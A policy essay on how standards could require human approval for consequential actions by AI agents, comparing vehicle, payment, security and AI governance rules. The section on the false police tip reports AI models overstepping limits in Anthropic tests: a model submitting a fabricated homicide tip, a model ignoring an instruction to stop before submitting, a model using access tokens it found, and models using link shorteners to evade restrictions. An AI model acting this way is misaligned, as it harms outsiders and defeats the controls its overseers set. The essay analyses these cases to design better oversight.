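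Before approving a type of vehicle, the authority audits the carmaker's documents and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. The carmaker must also identify the approved software by number, notify the authority of modifications, and report serious crashes. Each year it reports figures such as the distance driven with the system active and how often the car had to stop because the driver didn't respond. The required figures don't include how often drivers accepted or refused a proposed manoeuvre, so the authority couldn't tell from them if drivers were confirming everything. A standard for agents can easily require these figures, because the gate can count every approval and refusal.

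The first set of major amendments soon shifted the balance between permission and intervention. It allowed the system to start manoeuvres itself, and allowed carmakers to stop asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel in some conditions. No participating country objected within six months, so the amendments became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025).

Some of the new wording is looser. The original flatly prohibited the system from starting a confirmed manoeuvre if the lane was blocked or the reason for the manoeuvre had gone. In the text printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), the system "shall aim" not to do so. The regulation uses "shall aim to" for requirements that a system may not always be able to meet. When the system is not asking for hands on the wheel, the carmaker must normally assume that a driver needs at least one second to respond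 to an order to take control. At 130 km/h, the car travels 36 metres in one second.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, describes the second set of amendments, which would extend system-initiated manoeuvres to roads other than motorways and to periods when drivers may take their hands off the wheel. They would also improve driver monitoring. The proposal passed at the June 2026 sessions of the UN vehicle forum, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026).

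China's representative had asked in January whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to fix safety problems, which doesn't answer the question. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the new freedoms brought driver assistance too close to automated driving. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects more strongly in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). It argues that drivers become less attentive as systems improve, that watching the road does not prove that a driver is ready to act, and that the driver is still fully responsible in law.

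The rules changed twice in under two years, before the yearly reports could have shown much. Supporters could reply that a car which keeps asking for confirmation may distract its driver, and that better monitoring may compensate for fewer requests, and they may be right. But similar revisions could weaken a permission standard without anyone repealing the clause that requires approval, if each one moves a few more actions into a category that needs only notice. The drafters should therefore require evidence from use, including refusals and near misses, before an action stops needing approval.

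### Payments that need approval for one amount and one payee

European payment law does use such evidence. When somebody pays online, the bank or card company must generally use strong customer authentication. The customer proves who they are with two independent elements, drawn from something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a fingerprint). The EU's second Payment Services Directive sets out the basic duty, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) gives the technical details.

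For remote payments, Article 5 of the regulation ties each approval to one transaction. The customer must see the amount and the payee, and changing either one invalidates the resulting code. A permission standard could copy this rule almost word for word. Approval to pay one supplier $40,000 would then not cover a payment of $41,000, a payment to a different supplier, or a second payment next week.

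The regulation has exemptions because customers would not tolerate a full check for every small purchase. Remote payments of up to €30 can skip the check until they add up to €100 or the customer has made five in a row, depending on which limit the provider uses. Customers can also exempt payees by putting them on a trusted list. Companies that pay through dedicated corporate systems can be exempt if the national authority is satisfied that those systems are equally secure. The purchasing agent might well fall under this corporate exemption, and then its permission gate could be the only check on each payment.

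The most instructive exemption is Article 18, *Transaction risk analysis*. A provider may skip strong authentication for a payment that its monitoring identifies as low-risk, as long as its fraud rate for that type of payment is low enough. The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2017) sets the fraud-rate limits, which are lower for larger payments.

| Largest payment that can be exempt | Maximum fraud rate, card payments | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
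|---:|---:|---:|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A provider that wants to exempt card payments of up to €500 must therefore keep fraud to €100 per million euros. For payments of up to €100, the limit is €1,300 per million. This exemption isn't available above €500.

Under Article 19, *Calculation of fraud rates*, providers measure fraud by value and include money that they later recover. They must monitor the figures at least every quarter. If the rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, the provider must stop using the exemption until the rate comes down again. An auditor must check the method and the reported rates every year. The auditor must be external in the first year and at least every third year after that, but can be an independent employee in other years.

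The payment rules relax a permission requirement much better than the car rules do, because a provider earns the exemption through its results and loses it when they get worse. This approach depends on observing systems in use. Papakonstantinou and colleagues complain that AI assurance makes little provision for such observation and consists almost entirely of checks before release.

The calculation is flawed, though, because the fraud rate covers all of a provider's payments of the relevant type, including those that went through strong authentication. Suppose a card provider exempts a tenth of its payments by value and has a fraud rate of 0.05 per cent on them, but only 0.005 per cent on the rest. Its overall rate is 0.0095 per cent, just inside the limit for €500, even though fraud is ten times as common among the exempt payments. For agents, a certifier should calculate the error rate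 for unapproved actions separately. Otherwise a developer could hide a high error rate on those actions by including many safe, carefully approved ones in the total.

The directive's rules on losses are tougher than anything in the AI bills. Under Article 74, if the customer's provider doesn't require strong authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. The provider may use an exemption to make paying easier, but it then bears the loss if a payment was unauthorised. If the seller or the seller's provider fails to accept strong authentication, it must compensate the customer's provider.

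Using the check doesn't free the provider from liability either. When a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider has to prove that the payment was authenticated and correctly recorded. Under Article 72, a record showing that a card or banking app was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed. A court might likewise decide that an approval log isn't enough to prove approval if the approver left her password where others could see it.

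The main weakness is that fraudsters have learned to get the customer's approval. A caller who claims to be from the bank can persuade a customer to approve a transfer to a "safe account". The customer sees the correct amount and account number, and the code works as intended, but it doesn't prove that the customer knew whose account it was.

Newer EU rules address this in two ways. Since October 2025, the Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to compare the payee's name with the account number before the customer authorises a transfer, and to warn of a mismatch. That check could have caught the purchasing agent's change to a supplier's bank details. The Payment Services Regulation, provisionally agreed by the European Parliament and the member states in November 2025, would require banks to refund customers deceived by somebody posing as their bank. The Commission's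 original proposal for that regulation would also let both authentication elements come from the same category, such as two things the customer has, if they were independent, but would keep the link to one amount and one payee.

After several years of requiring approval, European lawmakers concluded that approval should not always determine who bears the loss. The problem will be harder for an AI permission standard, because an agent that requests approval for a payment may also write the summary that the approver reads.

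### What AI standards require so far

Few governments have experience with permission rules for AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements under an indicator that combines risk mitigation, limits on permissions and control over deployment. Because the indicator covers more than permissions, the share with a specific rule on human permission may be lower.

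The best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and covers an organisation's process for managing AI. Auditors check whether the organisation has defined the scope of that process, assessed risks and effects on people, chosen controls, audited itself and corrected what went wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies each omission. The accompanying guidance mentions human reviewers with the authority to override an AI system's decisions.

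None of this amounts to a permission requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't list actions that need approval or set a maximum rate of unapproved ones, and an auditor doesn't have to make the purchasing agent attempt a forbidden payment. Like any other management-process certificate, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't show that the approval gate works.

The European standards should eventually be more specific. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's recognised standards bodies, is writing standards to support the AI Act. One draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It is meant to give technical content to Article 14 of the Act, which is mainly about people being able to oversee and interrupt high-risk systems. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures, including the option of skipping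 a final vote, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. The oversight standard was still in development in 2026. A developer can use the draft as a guide, but following it brings no presumption of conformity until the Commission has published a reference to the finished standard in the Official Journal.

HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has a requirement that deals directly with agents. AI applications must be designed to let human operators evaluate the model's outputs before relying on them and intervene, "if deemed necessary", in actions the model initiates, such as sending emails or modifying records.

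An assessor examines this requirement in five steps:

1. Policy: does the organisation have a policy on both points?
2. Procedure: do its procedures explain how to carry the policy out?
3. Implemented: do both abilities exist in the application, using a sample where possible?
4. Measured: does the organisation measure whether they work?
5. Managed: does it have a process for dealing with the problems it finds?

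These steps are a sensible template, and the third has the assessor look at the application itself. But the suggested test only confirms that operators can evaluate outputs and intervene, so a working "cancel" button could satisfy an assessor even if nobody is there to press it. For the first two steps, HITRUST also allows unwritten policies and procedures, subject to its scoring rules.

HITRUST's requirement is weaker than one of the documents it cites, the 2025 list of risks for language-model applications from OWASP, a software security group. HITRUST refers specifically to the list's sixth measure against "excessive agency", which is to have a person approve high-impact actions before the system takes them. But HITRUST requires only an ability to intervene. One possible reason is that HITRUST adds this requirement to every assessment that covers the security of AI systems, and many of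 those systems take no high-impact actions.

AIUC-1 comes closer to requiring human permission. It is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that combines certification with insurance. Its control on unsafe tool calls requires technical limits on what an agent can do through its tools, and suggests human approval of sensitive operations as one measure. A related control has outside experts test the agent's tool calls at least every three months, which is an advantage over an annual audit. Another covers feedback and intervention while the agent is running. However, the developer has considerable freedom over which operations count as sensitive and whether to control them through approval or in some other way, so two certified agents could treat the same $40,000 payment quite differently.

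The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has so far published more about oversight processes than about requiring human permission. One aim of its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is for organisations to define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. In February 2026 NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. It was still collecting comments that spring, and the concept paper contains nothing that a certifier could test.

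For years, NIST's catalogue of security controls for federal computer systems, SP 800-53, has included a usable permission clause called dual authorization. An organisation using it lists certain commands or actions, and the system must not carry them out until two authorised people have approved. NIST suggests rotating the people involved to make collusion harder. It wrote the control with human administrators in mind, but the control's requirements don't depend on who or what issues the command. NIST is already adapting the catalogue for AI agents, and including this control would be an easy way to turn "human oversight" into a checkable rule.

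### Which texts require permission

The quickest way to classify a requirement is to work out what happens if nobody responds.

| Text | If nobody responds | What it requires | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13851, two-hand controls | The machine doesn't move | Permission, for as long as the dangerous movement lasts | Physical tests and calculated failure rates |
| UN Regulation No 171, manoeuvres the driver confirms | The car stays in its lane | Permission | Document audit, road tests, yearly reports |
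| UN Regulation No 171, manoeuvres the system starts | The car changes lane | Notice and the ability to intervene | Document audit, road tests, yearly reports |
| EU strong customer authentication | The payment fails, unless it is exempt | Permission for one amount and one payee | Transaction records, fraud rates, audits |
| NIST SP 800-53, dual authorization | The command doesn't run | Permission from two people | Examination and testing of the system |
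| AIUC-1, unsafe tool calls | Depends on the limits the developer chose | Technical limits, possibly including permission | Documents and quarterly outside tests |
| HITRUST requirement | The action can go ahead | The ability to intervene | Five-step assessment |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No rule | A managed and documented process | Audit of the organisation |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No rule | A documented process | None required, as it is voluntary |

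Most of the texts that require permission require it for a specific act, such as a press stroke, a lane change or a payment. Dual authorization is more general, but it has no effect until an organisation writes its own list of commands. General AI standards had to cover chatbots, medical software and purchasing agents in the same document, which may be why they require only intervention or process. A legislature that wants to require permission could commission separate standards for payments, medical records and other kinds of work. Each would be narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 and would have to name the actions that need permission.

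## Which actions should need permission

A list of consequential actions has to be clear enough that two certifiers would agree on whether a given tool call needed permission. "Payments above $5,000" is clear enough, but "high-impact actions" isn't. However, precise entries cover only the situations the drafters thought of, and an agent with web access will run into others.

### A false tip to the police

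In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the form for a real case, claiming to remember somebody "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields blank and sent the form.

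Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour the company found, and describes the cases' real-world impact as minimal. The instructions given to the model that sent police a false murder tip prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They "did not rule out form submissions", according to the passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A false murder tip is arguably destructive, but "destructive" more naturally suggests deleting files, and the instructions left the model to interpret the word.

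Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. If so, a drafter can't rely on the model's good intentions to fill gaps in a list of actions that need permission.

The tip did little harm because the site treated it as spam and investigators never received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days after the tip, and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

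Anthropic had used a list of forbidden actions, which allows anything not listed. It could instead have listed permitted actions, which might have included opening pages, following links and typing into search boxes. The model would then have needed approval for anything else, including sending a tip to the police, even though nobody had thought about police forms.

A list of actions that need permission works only if software outside the model enforces it. In a related case, Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form, but the model submitted it several times because it wrongly predicted another confirmation page. The software also has to recognise a submission, which is hard when the agent uses a browser and its tool call specifies only where on the screen to click. The software may have to inspect what the browser is about to send, or restrict the agent to certain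 sites.

The permitted list would have made the test much less useful. Anthropic wanted to see the model invent and perform tasks on pages nobody had chosen in advance, and many tasks on web pages involve forms. Booking a table, asking for a quote and reporting a pothole would all have needed a person's approval. Anthropic could have supplied practice copies of the pages, but those are expensive to build and can fail. An unreleased Anthropic model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

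Relying on the forbidden list also disrupted Anthropic's own work. The company has now cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Other companies are apparently more cautious about letting agents submit forms. Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, a Czech news report, says that OpenAI's guidance recommends letting agents contact only approved addresses, and that Google expects the user to confirm before its browsing agent sends a message or form.

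### Six tests for the drafter

A drafter can apply six tests to decide which actions can go on the permitted list. An action that fails any of them should need permission.

Reversibility depends on whether the deployer can undo the action alone, and how soon anyone would notice that it needed undoing. The manufacturer can restore a deleted draft from a backup. It can't recall an email, and it needs the bank's help, and often the recipient's, to recover a transfer. A supplier's old bank details are easy to restore, but several payments may have gone to the new account before anyone notices the change.

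The change in the earlier example, which led to a loss of $2 million, shows why an action's value has to mean the amount it puts at risk. Similarly, a contract at $3,000 a month for five years commits the company to $180,000, but a rule based only on the first invoice would allow it without permission.

Some actions don't harm the company but do harm people who have no part in the transaction. The police tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, or given a grieving family false hope. A purchasing agent could similarly harm a supplier by reporting it to a credit agency for a debt it doesn't owe. Those harmed can't negotiate with the deployer to limit what the agent may do, so the standard has to protect them.

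An action has legal effect if it creates, changes or ends somebody's rights or duties, as accepting a supplier's terms does, or if it makes a statement to a public authority. Existing law may not deter an agent from making false statements. Knowingly giving the police false information is an offence in Pennsylvania, but the statute refers to "a person", as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic reveals AI model submitted false homicide tip to police* points out.

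Access to new systems or data matters because it lets the agent do more. In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 was looking for information from a local government's property map. It found access tokens, which work much like passwords, in a settings file that the site sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the server directly. A rule that the agent may use only credentials issued to it clearly covers this case, which a rule against logging in might miss.

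The last test is cumulative effect. One email asking a supplier for a discount is harmless, but 3,000 in an afternoon could ruin the company's relations with its suppliers. The permission gate therefore has to track how many actions the AI takes as well as check each one.

### From tests to a list

A drafter could combine the tests into a score, for example by giving each action 0 to 3 points on each of the first five tests and requiring permission at 6 points or more. A $20,000 payment to a supplier of ten years' standing gets 3 for irreversibility, 2 for value and 1 for legal effect, so it needs permission. The police tip might get 3 for its effect on outsiders, 1 for irreversibility and 1 for legal effect, a total of 5, so it would go ahead without permission. So would the change of bank details, which gets perhaps 1 point when scored on its face.

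Adding the points lets a harmless result on one test cancel a terrible result on another. The drafter can fix this by requiring permission whenever any single test gets 3 points. That rule covers the police tip, but it covers the change of bank details only if whoever assigns the points considers what happens afterwards. If the agent's own model assigns them, the model in effect decides when permission is required.

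Scoring helps people write a list, but the gate should check only facts that require no judgement, such as the amount, account number or web address. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this.

| Type of action | Goes ahead without approval | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to $5,000 to an account a person has already approved, within that supplier's monthly allowance | Every other payment |
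| Supplier records | Notes and delivery preferences | Bank details, legal name, and the phone number or email used to verify changes |
| Messages | Set forms of query about orders and invoices, sent to suppliers on record, up to a daily limit | All other messages |
| Web forms | Searches and delivery tracking on listed sites | Every other submission |
| Contracts | Preparing a draft | Accepting, renewing or ending one |
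| Data and access | Reading orders, invoices and supplier records | Any other data source, login or tool |
| Anything else | Nothing | Everything |

The last row makes this a list of permitted actions, so a consequential action can be defined as any action that the standard's list doesn't allow or that exceeds the limits set there. A short list of forbidden actions is still worth having for things that no approver should be able to authorise through the agent, such as changing the agent's own payment limits, editing the list of approvers or deleting the agent's records.

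The supplier's phone number is in the right-hand column because a careful company calls the supplier before accepting new bank details. If a fraudster has already got the agent to change the number, the call will go to the fraudster.

The extra work created by the last row depends on how often the agent attempts an action that is not on the list. If 2 per cent of its 19,400 routine actions were not on the list, approvers would have 388 more requests a month, which would take about 13 hours at two minutes each. The number should fall as the deployer adds common cases, but a deployer under pressure could add everything. The standard should therefore name the entries that no deployer may move to the left-hand column and set a maximum for each limit. The certificate should record the limits in force.

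### Where other texts draw the line

California's SB 833 would have required a person to review and approve "any plan or action" before execution when a state agency used AI to run or control access to critical infrastructure, including dams, energy, transport and water. A person would also have had to monitor the system in real time. These requirements are in the latest version of the bill, whose text appears in CalMatters' *SB 833*. Senator McNerney introduced the bill in 2025 alongside his certification bill, SB 813. It began as a statement that the legislature intended to prohibit AI from making or executing plans on critical infrastructure.

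That wording doesn't distinguish consequential actions from minor ones. A system that adjusts pumps at a waterworks might make thousands of small changes a day, and each would have needed approval. The bill therefore included an exception. If the agency's oversight staff determined that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the system's operation, the agency would review the system's actions periodically instead. The bill didn't define substantial disruption, and the agency's own employees would have decided what qualified. An agency could thus have replaced permission with review for its most dangerous system because approval was inconvenient.

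An earlier version required agencies to report events such as a financial loss above $50,000, a significant disruption lasting more than an hour, or a breach of sensitive data affecting more than 100 people. The drafters used these thresholds only for reporting. Requiring approval for actions that could cause such events would have been a better rule, because most pump adjustments would not have needed approval.

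The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025, and an Assembly committee backed it 15 to 0 in July, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833*. The legislature was still holding the bill in committee on 13 August 2026. McNerney had introduced a narrower bill, SB 1011, that February. It would apply to electricity and gas utilities and keep people involved in high-risk decisions rather than all of them, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*.

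Singapore's government rejects blanket approval outright. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, considers continuous oversight of all agent work "impractical at scale". It recommends approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and distinguishes four levels of human involvement:

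- A person approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment or any change to a database.
- The agent asks for approval only if something fails or the stakes are critical, for example before it deletes a database or pays more than a set amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though somebody may audit its actions later.

The purchasing agent is between the middle two. It can make a small payment without approval but needs approval for even a single change to a bank account number. Singapore's framework also separates reading data from changing it, and internal systems from external ones. A gate can check both distinctions easily, and they make good column headings for a first draft.

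The framework leaves each organisation to decide the set amount and the meaning of "high-stakes", which is reasonable for guidance but not enough for a certificate. A summary by the law firm CMS, *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*, adds that human involvement should increase with the complexity of the task. Complexity is a poor guide to which actions need permission. Reconciling 400 invoices is complicated but mostly harmless, whereas the simple act of changing one account number can misdirect a payment.

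American state laws on automated decisions define similar terms, but they address a different problem. Colorado's AI Act, as first passed in 2024, defined a "consequential decision" as one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. California's privacy regulations define a "significant decision" using a similar but shorter list.

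Under these definitions, none of the purchasing agent's 600 actions would normally count, and neither would the police tip, since nobody was applying for anything. The Colorado act also let people appeal an adverse decision to a human reviewer, but did not require approval beforehand. A drafter could borrow the act's list for agents that screen tenants or job applicants, where the main danger is the legal effect on an individual. The list would cover almost none of the actions of agents that pay for, publish or delete things.

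### What the threshold costs

If a person had to approve all 20,000 of the purchasing agent's actions and spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take about 167 hours a month, which is a full-time job. Thirty seconds is also barely enough time to open an invoice. If only the 600 consequential actions needed approval, the person could spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 hours.

The total of 600 consequential actions a month depends on the payment threshold. Suppose the agent makes 1,500 payments a month, worth $9 million in total, and 400 of them are above a $5,000 threshold. The other 200 consequential actions, such as changes to bank details and contracts, need approval regardless of the threshold.

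| Payments need approval above | Approvals a month | Hours at two minutes each | Payments made without approval |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | 1,700 | 57 | $0 |
| $1,000 | 1,100 | 37 | $0.24 million |
| $5,000 | 600 | 20 | $1.49 million |
| $10,000 | 380 | 13 | $3.03 million |
| $50,000 | 230 | 8 | $6.03 million |

Raising the threshold from $5,000 to $10,000 saves about seven hours a month, worth $367 at $50 an hour, but lets another $1.54 million of payments go out without approval each month. The average payment in that band is $7,000, so the approvals pay for themselves if they prevent one wrong payment of that size every 19 months.

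Lowering the threshold to $1,000 would cost an extra $833 a month. Payments between $1,000 and $5,000 average $2,500, so approvers would have to prevent one wrong payment every three months to cover this. That may still be worthwhile, but the case is weaker, and weaker still if tired approvers start missing mistakes among the larger payments. With a $50,000 threshold, the agent could make the $40,000 payment on Friday evening without asking anyone.

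These calculations include only the deployer's own staff costs and losses. A company that relies on them will set the threshold too high for actions that could harm outsiders, which is another reason for the standard to set a maximum.

### Small payments and large plans

A clause that requires approval for payments above $5,000 lets an agent make eight payments of $5,000, totalling $40,000, without approval. The agent can do this without being dishonest. If the gate blocks one large payment and returns an error, a model that has learned to complete its tasks may try smaller amounts. Anthropic describes most of the behaviour in its report as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. For example, several models used free link-shortening services to get around a limit on the length of the web addresses they could open.

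The remedy is a running total for each payee over, say, the previous 30 days. A total that resets on the first of the month would allow $5,000 on the 31st and another $5,000 the next morning. The gate should count by bank account as well as by supplier name, because one fraudster can register several suppliers. It should also add up payments across all the company's agents, because two agents with a $5,000 limit each could otherwise pay $10,000 between them. Singapore's framework notes that companies commonly divide work among several agents with separate permissions.

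Running totals also flag legitimate payments. A supplier that receives $1,500 a week reaches $6,000 in the fourth week. An approver can prevent this by setting a monthly allowance for that supplier, as in the list above. A cap on the total of all unapproved payments is a much weaker check. Ordinary small payments already come to $1.49 million a month, so a cap set 10 per cent higher could let through nearly $150,000 of bad ones.

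Approving a whole plan saves time but creates the opposite problem, because one decision covers many actions. If the 600 actions came in 60 plans of ten, and each plan took five minutes to read, the approver would need five hours a month instead of 20. But SB 833's phrase "any plan or action" might have allowed an agency to approve a plan without ever looking at the individual actions.

Whether it is safe to approve a whole plan at once depends on how much the plan leaves open. If it lists ten invoices with their payees, accounts and amounts, approving it is a quicker way of approving ten payments. If it says "settle the outstanding packaging invoices", the agent still has to work out which invoices are outstanding and where to send the money. A supplier may email a "corrected" account number after the approval. The agent may also drift from the plan, which Singapore's framework lists among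 the ways agents fail.

A standard can let people approve whole plans, provided the approval covers only actions whose important details appear in the plan. A different payee or amount would need a new approval, as under the European payment rules, and so would a different account or an added step. The approval should also expire after a few days. Approving a plan that leaves most decisions for later would rightly save no time, because the resulting actions would still need their own approval.

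### The case against asking

The most obvious objection is delay. Many suppliers offer a discount for prompt payment. If a 2 per cent discount on $40,000 runs out on Saturday, waiting until Monday costs the manufacturer $800. Delay can also be dangerous. An electricity grid has to respond to a fault within seconds, and a system that waits for a person may cause the blackout that the permission rule was meant to prevent.

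For purchasing, most of the delay comes from how the company organises approvals. It can appoint a deputy to approve purchases in the evening, and an agent that detects an approaching deadline can request approval on Thursday. Paying $800 now and then is also cheap compared with losing $40,000 once.

For emergencies, a person can approve certain responses in advance, so that the system may isolate a faulty power line at once but has to ask before reconnecting it. This works when stopping is safer than continuing, which is often the case, but not when stopping would cut off a hospital's power. Permission is the wrong safeguard for systems that have to take high-stakes actions every few seconds in conditions nobody can specify beforehand, and the standard should explicitly exclude them. SB 833's exception would have kept these systems under the rule but dropped the approval requirement.

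The cost of the approver's time is easier to justify. Twenty hours a month at $50 an hour comes to $1,000. If six of the month's 600 requests are wrong and the approver catches three of the six, the company pays about $333 for each mistake it prevents. That is worth paying to stop a misdirected $40,000 payment, but not a duplicate order of printer paper.

The hardest objection to measure is that permission rules make agents less useful. A company may buy an agent because it works all night, and if it spends the night waiting for approval, the company may switch to an uncertified agent or stop using one. Opponents of permission rules can fairly say that drafters see the bad payments a rule prevents but not the useful work it discourages. In the purchasing case the loss is probably small, because 97 per cent of actions go ahead without approval. For an agent that negotiates contracts, nearly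 every useful action would be consequential, so a permission rule would reduce it to an assistant that prepares drafts. Some buyers would be happy with that, but a developer selling an autonomous negotiator would have little reason to seek the certificate.

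## What counts as a human final decision, and how to check that one was made

A permission gate can record that somebody clicked "approve", but not whether they thought about the request first. A standard that requires people to make the final decisions must therefore define what counts as a decision and give certifiers a way to check that approvers are making them. Several laws already contain a definition, mostly because they treat decisions that people make with a computer's help differently from those a computer makes alone.

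### Legal tests of human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based "solely" on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that a law authorises. Under guidance that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid the rule merely by having an employee sign everything. The employee's involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The employee must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision.

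In *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a less obvious way around Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a person known in the case as OQ, and a lender had then refused OQ a loan. Formally, the lender had made the decision and SCHUFA had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (wording quoted by the law firm Michalsons).

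The court relied on a factual finding that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. The judges also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation, according to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. They sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to consider a German exemption, so the judgment didn't settle whether SCHUFA's scoring was lawful. But it means a person's formal power to decide isn't enough if the person hardly ever departs from the machine's output.

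California's privacy rules on automated decision-making technology use a similar test. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. According to the National Law Review, this means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Decisions with human involvement fall outside the rules, according to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*. This gives businesses a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do, since paying someone to approve outputs without reviewing them may be cheaper than complying.

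American medical law has a comparable exemption. Under a 2016 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, some software that recommends diagnoses or treatments doesn't count as a medical device. One of the conditions is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Under the Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance, which it has since revised, software for time-critical decisions didn't qualify for the exemption, partly because clinicians wouldn't have time for this review. However, the software only has to make the review possible, so the developer doesn't have to show that any clinician actually does it.

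California's health insurance law is stricter about what the person must consider. Only a licensed physician or other licensed professional who is competent in the specific clinical issues may deny care as medically unnecessary, and they must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Since January 2025, SB 1120 has barred AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground of medical necessity.

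Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, once the Act's duties for those systems apply. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Awareness is a modest goal, because people can know about this tendency and still give in to it.

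Article 14 includes one true permission rule. When a system identifies somebody remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a railway station to a watch list, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule if they consider two confirmations disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, which include the uses where a false match can do the most damage.

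These tests come down to five conditions.

| Condition | Where it appears | For the purchasing approver |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | All the texts, though the clinical-software exemption takes it for granted | Her refusal stops the payment, without a manager having to agree |
| Competence | All the texts, in different words | She knows what a normal invoice from this supplier looks like |
| Information | All the texts | She can see the invoice and the supplier's previous bank details as well as the agent's request |
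| Time | The 2022 guidance on clinical software | She has enough time to compare them |
| Freedom to refuse | Article 14, in part, through the power to disregard the output | Nobody marks her down for refusing or for holding up the queue |

Freedom to refuse is separate from authority. An approver can have full authority to reject a payment and still know that her manager will complain every time she does. Legislators have mostly left out time and freedom, which are also the easiest conditions for an employer to take away without changing anyone's job description.

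### Reviews that took 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, reviewed some of its claims. Software called PxDx checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on Cigna's list of those that made the billed procedure necessary. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who signed the denials in batches. Internal documents showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and took an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

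At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all 300,000 claims. Spending two minutes on each would have taken 10,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the two months. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that fifty claims took ten seconds.

Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors whose job was to accept or overturn the software's result. A certifier who checked only their licences and signatures would have found nothing wrong. But former employees said the doctors didn't see patient records. Cigna also sent each doctor a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them no reason to slow down.

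Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for one of the patients, a doctor named Nick van Terheyden, even though the test had found a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, but he would almost certainly have needed a test to document one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. The second doctor presumably spent longer than 1.2 seconds on the case and still got it wrong, so giving approvers more time doesn't guarantee better decisions.

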